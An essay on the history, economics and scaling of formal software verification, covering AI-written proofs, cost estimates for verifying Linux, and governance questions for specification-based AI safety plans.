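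Much of the science was done even though the institution was never created. Some of the rest followed in 2026, when Anthropic and Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries after a few weeks of work by Claude. The proofs establish freedom from crashes, which is near the bottom of Hoare and Misra's scale, but a collection of ordinary programs with machine-checked proofs is much like the repository they wanted. They had planned an international organisation largely because they needed 1,000 person-years of skilled labour, and AI now supplies most of that labour.

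### Maturity as a result or as a condition

Hoare and Misra described maturity as something the project would produce. If it succeeded, they wrote, computing would "demonstrate its maturity as a respectable branch of engineering science". They knew that widespread use of the tools would raise educational, commercial and legal questions, and they deliberately postponed these until the tools existed.

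Two years later the organisers were more concerned about the conditions for success. Hoare, Misra and colleagues warned in *The Verified Software Initiative* (2007) that too few scientists had the right training and that computer scientists had little experience of long international collaborations. Universities rewarded quick publications more than good tools, and many software companies cared more about market share than about correctness. In *40 Years of Formal Methods* (2014), Bjørner and Havelund regretfully concluded that formal methods had not succeeded, and blamed eight obstacles in universities and industry.

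Steve Omohundro comes closest to saying that civilisation is not mature enough. Alan Turing published a proof of a program in 1949, and Omohundro thinks computer science should have become a mathematical discipline from then on. Instead, people who worked on proofs met with misunderstanding and hostility. Omohundro thinks humanity is far behind where it should be and fears that earlier generations' sloppiness could now be its downfall.

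These complaints combine several claims that need separate answers. People may lack the skills for verification, fail to cooperate on it, or disagree about what to prove. AI affects each of these problems differently.

### Proofs that nobody reads

An older argument implies that better training and organisation would not help. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and tend to notice mistakes along the way. They argued that nobody does this with proofs about programs because those proofs are too long and dull.

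De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and receives a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". That is 67 lines of proof per line of code, a good guess that falls between seL4's original ratio and its current one. The programmer has to take the proof on faith, and still doesn't know what the program will do outside the conditions that the specification assumes. Engineers who believe such a message may also leave out safeguards, which would make any failure a disaster. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had already left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

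They expected the verifier to return "NOT VERIFIED" every time, because production software is full of patches, user interfaces and error messages that nobody can specify neatly.

The paper made people angry. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called it "very ugly" in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, and objected that proofs had already greatly increased people's confidence in particular programs. Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when an editor chose the paper decades later for a book of classic papers, a colleague of the editor complained about its tone.

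Donaldson (2010) replies more usefully that a verifier that fails to prove a program correct can often show the programmer an input on which the program goes wrong. If it has found 20 real bugs this way and then reports success, the programmer has good reason to believe the result. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proof is a social activity but see no conflict with checking proofs by machine.

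seL4 and the Airbus programs were verified, so the prediction that verifiers would always reject programs was wrong. The warning about misplaced trust was more accurate. IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed, and the verified distributed systems lost data because of false assumptions about networks and disks. These failures are a good reason to keep testing verified software and to keep its safeguards.

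Today's proofs are even less readable than the ones in the paper, since nobody will ever read Claude's 180 million lines. But people can trust a proof they haven't read if they trust the checker, and people do scrutinize checkers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in an interview with Lorica (*When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026) that two of Lean's independent checkers have themselves been verified and that a third verified one is on the way.

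Specifications get much less attention than proof checkers because each project needs its own specification. Few people outside the Signal project, for example, have a reason to study the trusted lines behind its proofs. De Millo and colleagues are still right on this point. With AI, nobody needs to read the proof, but it is also easy to produce more specifications than people will ever discuss.

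### Too few experts, and too little demand for them

Scarce expertise was an obstacle for most of the history of verification. At Hoare's planning meeting, one speaker said that programmers can't write specifications because nobody has trained them, and won't write them because they see no benefit. Training alone doesn't solve the second problem. In *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, Haigh describes an introductory course at the University of Manchester that taught every computer science student to write formal specifications in a language called VDM. He took the course in 1991, later developed databases and web applications, and found little call for VDM. Cliff Jones, the language's originator, recalled a publisher's warning that putting "formal" in a book's title would halve its sales.

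Hoare told the meeting about two industrial projects that had used formal methods very successfully in the design phase. In both cases, the company decided not to use them for its next project.

One reason programmers neglected proof is that ordinary software worked tolerably well without it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this the "Hoare Paradox", because Hoare and others had expected unproved software to become dangerously unreliable as it grew. In *Retrospective* (2009), Hoare admitted this mistake. He had underestimated testing, which drives careless programmers out of the profession and teaches the others to concentrate. On this view, neglecting proof was partly a reasonable choice by people for whom proof was expensive and testing was good enough. Omohundro leaves this out when he describes a field that simply resisted correctness.

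One of Omohundro's critics in the same debate did not oppose the goal, but argued that the main problem is practical, because people don't know how to build provable safety into the systems they make or maintain. The critic therefore thought demonstrations and tutorials would help more than general principles, and that the easiest way to win people over was to show them that proofs are possible, affordable and useful to them personally.

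AI has removed most of the shortage of people who can write proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* (2026) estimated that AI would most plausibly speed up verification three to ten times over the next few years. Speedups since then have been much larger for some projects, such as the Signal proofs.

The shortage is now of people who can tell whether a specification is right. AI can draft specifications too, and newer models will do this better than the one tested on Python bug fixes, but someone still has to know what the software is for. In a hospital, a pharmacist knows whether a dose limit is correct but probably cannot read Lean. Training many more proof engineers would not help much here. Specifications that pharmacists can check, with examples of what each rule allows and forbids, would be more useful.

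### Who pays, and who uses the result

Verified software often fails to find users even when it is free. The analysis of cyber resilience cites miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic. Its developers worked on it for ten years, but most applications use the unverified OpenSSL, whose functions are so different that switching would mean rewriting part of each application. When Firefox adopted HACL*, the style of the generated code was a smaller obstacle. Old software poses other problems, because banks and governments still depend on COBOL, a 1959 language with many incompatible versions. Researchers who tried to define it formally in the 1990s covered only about 40% of it.

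Regulators could push companies to switch, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work finding that regulators themselves seem sceptical of proofs for critical software. AI can help with most of the technical obstacles by adapting interfaces, imitating a coding style or translating between tools with incompatible semantics, but it can't make a cautious water company replace software that appears to work.

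Open-source software also has a free-rider problem. Suppose verifying a popular library would cost $1 million and save each of 1,000 companies $20,000. Together they would save $20 million, but no single company would pay. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000, any one of them would gain by paying for it alone, so cheaper proofs make the problem much smaller. For 123 libraries, Anthropic and Theorem solved it by doing the work themselves. But the maintainers still have to accept the patches, and someone has to update the proofs whenever the code changes. The maintainers would do most of this work, mainly for the benefit of others.

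A company that owns and runs the software doesn't have this problem. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon Web Services spent four years replacing the program that decides who may access what in its cloud. The verified version went into service in early 2024 and is three times as fast as the old one. Its developers have since changed it quickly and with confidence. A third of the effort went into writing the specification, code and proofs, a third into compiling the result, and a third into testing and validation. Even if AI had done all the writing, two-thirds of the work would have remained, although AI can help with some of that too.

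Companies also have to be hurt by failures before they take up verification. Hoare used to expect that a fatal accident would persuade managers to use it, but this never happened. The response to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, was more testing. The software industry finally became interested because of hackers, who look for faults that no reasonable test would find. Omohundro similarly expects society to rebuild its infrastructure only after large AI-powered attacks, and wants detailed plans to be ready by then.

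Such attacks are becoming easier. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month of 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois argues that patching can't keep up, because an attacker needs only one bug and a defender has to find them all. But Galois sells verification, and its example also suggests that some companies will decide they don't need a proof if AI can cheaply remove most of the bugs attackers are likely to find.

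### Rivals who skip the cost

Competition between AI developers is a harder problem. Suppose two companies are each about to release a new AI, and proving it safe would take six months. Both might prefer that they both wait. But each gains customers by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so without an enforceable agreement neither waits. If the proof took only a few days, they would have much less to gain by skipping it.

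However, most of the cost of davidad's plan may come from the gatekeeper's caution rather than from the proofs. A system that only just met his target of 5% of the value of unrestricted AI would give up almost 95%, and a rival could offer customers what it gave up. Cheaper proofs would reduce this loss only if they also let the gatekeeper approve more actions. One critic doubted that getting everyone to accept such a loss would be politically possible.

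Supporters of the plan have similar doubts. Kolly and Segerie wrote that it needs strong global coordination, because an AI able to build the world model could probably also speed up AI research dangerously. The critical step in their roadmap was an agreement among the leading AI companies, by 2028 at the latest, to invest more in the plan together. About two years later, one of the plan's early supporters called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected. Governments were not seriously considering a joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre. The supporter thought other plans for safe AI faced the same difficulty. Another reader worried more about governance than about the technical challenges, both for this plan and for every other proposal to confine a powerful AI.

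This obstacle has little to do with how advanced verification is. Rivals may sign an agreement if each can check that the others are keeping it, and machine-checked proofs could help because anyone can recheck them. But a proof about one AI system does not show that a company has no other system running elsewhere, which would take inspections to establish.

### Who decides what the specification forbids

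Unlike a specification for a sorting program, a specification for an AI that affects millions of people needs something like a vote, because those people want different things. davidad's plan includes a bargaining procedure for this, but reviewers asked who would take part. People belong to overlapping groups such as families, cities and nations, and some would also want ecosystems represented. One reviewer expected that, at the highest level, political bargaining would take more work than the search for a good plan.

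Suppose an AI controls a reservoir that can supply 100 units of water a day in a dry summer. Farmers want a guarantee of at least 60 units and a city wants at least 50. That adds up to 110, so no controller can satisfy both, and a prover can show this immediately. Such a proof is helpful because people often don't notice that their demands conflict, as with the two Base64 specifications in Vero. But the farmers and the city would still have to decide how to divide the water, for example whether the farmers get 55 units and the city 45, or each gets 50.

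They also have to agree on the model. Michael Jackson, who worked on software requirements, argued in response to Hoare's challenge that any formal description of the real world is "inevitably imperfect". Suppose most experts think the supply will never fall below 100 units, but one team thinks it could fall to 80. Dalrymple's approach lets the model contain both possibilities, so nobody has to decide who is right. But the guarantee then has to hold at 80 units, so an agreement that divides 100 units between farmers and the city can't be guaranteed. Controlling what goes into the model therefore gives someone as much power as writing the rules, because adding a pessimistic assumption can block a plan and removing one can let a dangerous plan pass.

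davidad hoped to make agreement easier by forbidding only a few things, such as deaths from violence and pandemics. This is sensible, because people with very different values can agree that an AI should not kill them. Even a short list leads to disputes, though. If the rules protect people against pandemics and also against unwanted intrusions into their bodies, someone has to decide whether an AI may help to enforce compulsory vaccination. Someone also has to choose the acceptable probability of harm, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

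AI can inform these discussions by drafting rules, pointing out contradictions and showing each side what a proposed rule would permit. davidad wanted AI to search the rules for loopholes and several people to review and approve each rule. None of this settles whose approval counts, but existing institutions can settle it for limited systems. An aviation authority already decides how safe an aircraft has to be, and a water authority could decide how to share a reservoir. If the model covers a river that crosses a border, two governments have to agree on both the rules and the data. No existing body has the authority to decide these things for a model of the whole world.

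## What the cases imply for much larger programs

The largest programs in everyday use have tens of millions of lines of code, thousands of times as many as seL4. The projects so far offer several ways to estimate how much work it would take to verify such a program, but those projects proved very different things.

| Program | Size | Property | Lines of proof | Labour or time | Main assumptions |
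|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | functional correctness | 200,000 | 20 person-years | assembly and boot code, caches, a single core |
| CompCert compiler, 2009 | about 6,000 lines of Rocq | compiled program behaves like its source | about 32,000 | 3 person-years | reading of C source, translation to OCaml, processor model |
| mC2 kernel | 6,500 lines of C and assembly | functional correctness on several cores | not given | about 4 person-years | order of memory changes, start-up code, some drivers |
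| Airbus A340 flight control | 132,000 lines of C | no run-time errors | no proof script | 80 minutes of computing, after two years' work on Astrée | sensor ranges, Astrée itself |
| 123 open-source libraries, 2026 | 239 test programs | no crashes or memory errors | 180 million | a few weeks | models of RISC-V and Linux, one thread, inputs below 64 MiB |
| libsignal-cli, 2026 | 140,000 instructions | secrecy and authenticity of messages | 6.5 million | at most 20 person-weeks | cryptographic assumptions, processor model, no side channels |

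### Costs of other deployed systems

The survey by Huang and colleagues covers 32 deployed systems, at least 21 of which are still in use or under development. It gives both size and effort for 22 of them, including these:

| System | Thousands of lines | Properties proved | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-V | 105 | functional correctness, safety | 1.5 | 70,000 |
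| Ironclad Apps, secure server software | 85 | functional correctness, security | 3 | 28,000 |
| Eurofighter Typhoon software | 35 | functional correctness | 1.5 | 23,000 |
| Control software for a Dutch tunnel | 37 | safety, and that required events eventually happen | 8 | 4,600 |
| EiffelBase2, a library of data structures | 9.4 | functional correctness | 6 | 1,600 |
| SHOLIS, a system for helicopter operations on ships | 27 | functional correctness, security, time and memory limits | 19 | 1,400 |
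| s2n, Amazon's encryption library | 0.7 | functional correctness, security | over 3 | under 240 |

The survey's figures suggest that larger systems took less work per line. The median is about 23,000 lines per person-year for the 11 largest of the 22 systems and about 1,700 for the 11 smallest. This is probably because teams with large programs proved weaker properties or verified only a small part of the program, as with the Quark browser. The line counts are also not strictly comparable. The survey lists 135,000 lines for CompCert, which must include proofs, because the compiler itself had only about 6,000 lines in 2009.

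Huang and colleagues consider definitive answers about size, training and cost beyond the scope of their survey. They stress that even "automatic" verification takes human effort, because people run the tool, adjust the program, specification or proof, and try again. One earlier survey they summarise found that the success of a family of methods used in railways depended mainly on the quality of its tools. Another found that proof engineers keep getting more productive by borrowing techniques from programming. But good automation has not been enough to make verification common. Mugnier and colleagues report that programmers still rarely use tools like Dafny because of the effort involved.

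### An estimate for Linux

Linux is a natural test case because it is a kernel, like seL4, and anyone can count its lines. According to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026), the source had 41.6 million lines on 1 November. About 31.4 million were code, and the rest were comments and blank lines.

The original seL4 proof covered about 435 lines of C per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years and 40 million would take 92,000. Linux's 31.4 million lines of code would take 72,000. The newer projects lead to very different figures:

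| Starting point | Result for Linux | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's 435 lines per person-year | 72,000 person-years | multicore execution, and any rise in effort per line as a program grows |
| AI-written SPARK code, which took 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand | 1,800 to 3,600 person-years | computing, and the difficulty of verifying existing C |
| Signal's 20 person-weeks for 140,000 instructions, assuming five instructions per line of C | about 430 person-years | computing, which DeepMind has not disclosed, and the lack of ready-made definitions like those in cryptography |
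| seL4's original 23 lines of proof per line of code | 720 million lines of proof | security properties that the seL4 team proved later |
| cJSON's 1,600 lines of proof per line of code | 50 billion lines of proof | whether the output is correct |
| Vero's cost of roughly 10 cents per line of proof | $70 million to $5 billion, for the two volumes above | properties that the agents could not prove, and human review |

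The lower estimate of proof volume is only four times what Claude wrote for the 123 libraries in a few weeks. But that project produced 239 separate theorems, which agents could work on independently, whereas the parts of a kernel depend on one another. The higher estimate is probably far too high, because most of the cJSON proof seems to concern the C library and start-up code rather than cJSON itself. The dollar figures are the least certain, since they come from tiny programs. They also don't cover proofs that agents cannot yet find.

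Some parts of Linux would need much less work than seL4 did. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, by a writer named sk, counts 19.6 million lines of C and 8.4 million lines of header files, which mostly contain declarations. The drivers for AMD graphics chips alone have about 6.35 million lines, including long generated lists of hardware registers. There is little to prove about such a list, but someone has to check that it matches the chip. A computer also loads only the drivers for its own hardware, so a team could verify the kernel for one kind of machine first, as the seL4 team did.

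### Does effort grow with the square of size?

All these estimates assume that effort grows in proportion to size. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) gives evidence that it grows faster. The study examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large projects. Within each project, the size of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved.

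They measured the size of a statement by counting the distinct definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. For a lemma that mentions only the operation for deleting a thread, the count includes every definition that operation relies on. The size of a proof includes the proofs of all earlier lemmas it uses from the same project.

Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, reports that the fitted curves at first explained between 15% and 85% of the variation in proof size, depending on the project. One problem was that some statements include large definitions that their proofs never use. For example, "X or not X" is true whatever X means, so its proof takes one line even if X depends on 300 definitions. When the researchers left out such definitions, the curves explained 73% to 94% of the variation.

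Matichuk's explanation is that proving n properties of a k-line program takes about n × k lines of proof, much as every operation in seL4 has to preserve every invariant. A larger program usually has more properties to prove as well as more lines.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* extends this pattern to whole programs by combining it with two other findings from seL4, which Klein and colleagues summarise. The specification of each kernel operation grew in proportion to its code, and labour grew in proportion to the length of the proof. Together these suggest that a program with n lines takes

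20 · (n / 8,700)² person-years.

This comes to about 260 million person-years for Linux, or 3,600 times the first estimate. Even if AI made the work 100 times faster, it would still take 2.6 million person-years.

That figure is probably far too high, since it extrapolates a pattern among lemmas to a program thousands of times the size of seL4. Klein and colleagues note that the three studies did not measure exactly the same things, and leave open whether one can predict effort from them. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues tested the rule on a public collection of 215 Isabelle projects. It fitted well for only about 50, mainly in software verification, and even among the best-fitting projects the coefficient of the squared term varied from 0.07 to 21.29.

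The formula they fitted for one of these projects, a formal model of a Java-like language, also shows that growth can be slower than the word "quadratic" suggests. If x is the number of definitions that matter, the expected number of lines of proof is

0.12x² + 16.5x + 283.

This gives about 3,100 lines for 100 definitions and 8,400 for 200. Doubling the size of the statement therefore makes the proof about 2.7 times as long, rather than 4 times, because the middle term still matters at this size.

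Astrée's computing time shows a similar pattern. It took about 12 hours to analyze 400,000 lines and 50 hours to analyze 808,800 lines, though the two results come from different publications and possibly different computers. If time kept growing with the square of size, Astrée would take almost nine years to analyze a program as long as Linux, even if it could handle the code.

### How modules change the arithmetic

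Suppose verifying one piece of s lines takes effort proportional to s². A program of N lines contains N/s such pieces, so the total is proportional to

(N / s) · s² = N · s.

For a fixed module size, effort then grows only in proportion to N. With modules as large as seL4, the estimate for Linux is again 72,000 person-years. With modules of 500 lines, like most components of LionsOS, it falls to about 4,200.

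These figures leave out the work of showing that the modules fit together. Linux would have about 63,000 modules if it were divided into modules of 500 lines. If each interacts with at most five others, there are at most 157,000 connections to check. If any module can affect any other, there are about two billion pairs to check.

Linux is currently closer to the second case. Its drivers normally run with the same privileges as the rest of the kernel, so a faulty one can overwrite data that belongs to any other part. A sensible first step would be to prove that no part reads or writes memory it should not. This remains a single property however large the program grows. Once it is proved, a proof about one module can assume that the others do not overwrite that module's data.

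Developers could get some of the same benefit by rewriting modules in Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. By sk's count, Linux had about 114,000 lines of Rust, less than half a percent of its code.

### Checking hundreds of millions of lines

Computers also need time to check the proofs. Bourke, Daum and colleagues report in *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs* that the seL4 proofs, then about 390,000 lines, took eight hours to check. The proofs from Verisoft, another kernel project, had about 500,000 lines and took an estimated 12 hours. At seL4's speed, checking 720 million lines of proof would take about 20 months, and 50 billion lines about 118 years.

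These speeds date from around 2012, and today's computers are faster. Many computers can also share the work, because checking a proof requires only the statements of the earlier lemmas, not their proofs. If 1,000 computers divided the work perfectly, the two times would fall to 15 hours and six weeks. Memory could still be a problem, as it was for Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

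Delays are more harmful while people or agents are still writing the proof. If someone changes a definition that thousands of lemmas use, the checker may have to recheck them all before anyone knows what broke. The seL4 team built a cache to avoid rechecking lemmas whose definitions and supporting lemmas had not changed. Even with the cache, the checker could take tens of minutes just to read the definitions and statements.

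Linux also changes much faster than seL4. Its maintainers accepted 19,671 changes in the two weeks before 1 November, or about one a minute. Nearly 900 more changes would arrive during a 15-hour check of the whole proof. A verified Linux would therefore need modules and caches so that each check covers only the parts a change affects.

### Which cost dominates

Proof took by far the most effort in the original seL4 project, and probably also in CompCert and mC2. The Airbus engineers wrote no proofs by hand, and their effort went mainly into building the analyser and removing false alarms.

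AI has changed where most of the human effort goes. For Signal, reviewing the specification probably took the most effort. For the 123 libraries, it will probably be integration and upkeep. Integration and testing were also the largest part of the work on Amazon's authorization project.

Specifying Linux would be a huge job even if the proofs took no effort. seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines for 8,700 lines of C. At the same ratio, Linux would need almost 18 million lines of specification, while its source contains only about 540,000 lines of documentation in the main format its developers use. Reading 18 million lines once, at 200 lines an hour, would take about 50 person-years, which a large company could afford. Writing them would take far longer, because developers would have to agree on what each part should do.

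No single person would understand the proof of a much larger program. Bourke and colleagues say this was already true of the seL4 and Verisoft proofs. Klein and colleagues recommend proving short properties of a long specification, such as that no program can change another's data without permission. People can then check those properties even if they cannot check every detail of the specification.

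Maintaining a proof could take more work than writing it. Bourke and colleagues found that maintenance gradually becomes the main activity in a large proof project. Linux gained nearly half a million lines of code in the two weeks before 1 November. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, verifying them would take about 1,100 person-years. A new version appears roughly every two months, so if each added that much code, more than 6,000 people would have to work full time to keep up. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* that a record 3,021 developers contributed to the previous version.

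AI is also making Linux change faster. In *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*, Wallen quotes Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, as welcoming the "flood of AI-triggered work" at this stage of development, because it used to arrive mainly as late fixes. An agent that proposes a change could also be required to update the proof, which would remove most of the labour in the estimate above. If the change only makes the code faster, the specification stays the same and the checker can determine whether the new proof is valid. A change to what the kernel does also requires a new specification, and a maintainer has to decide whether the new behaviour is right.
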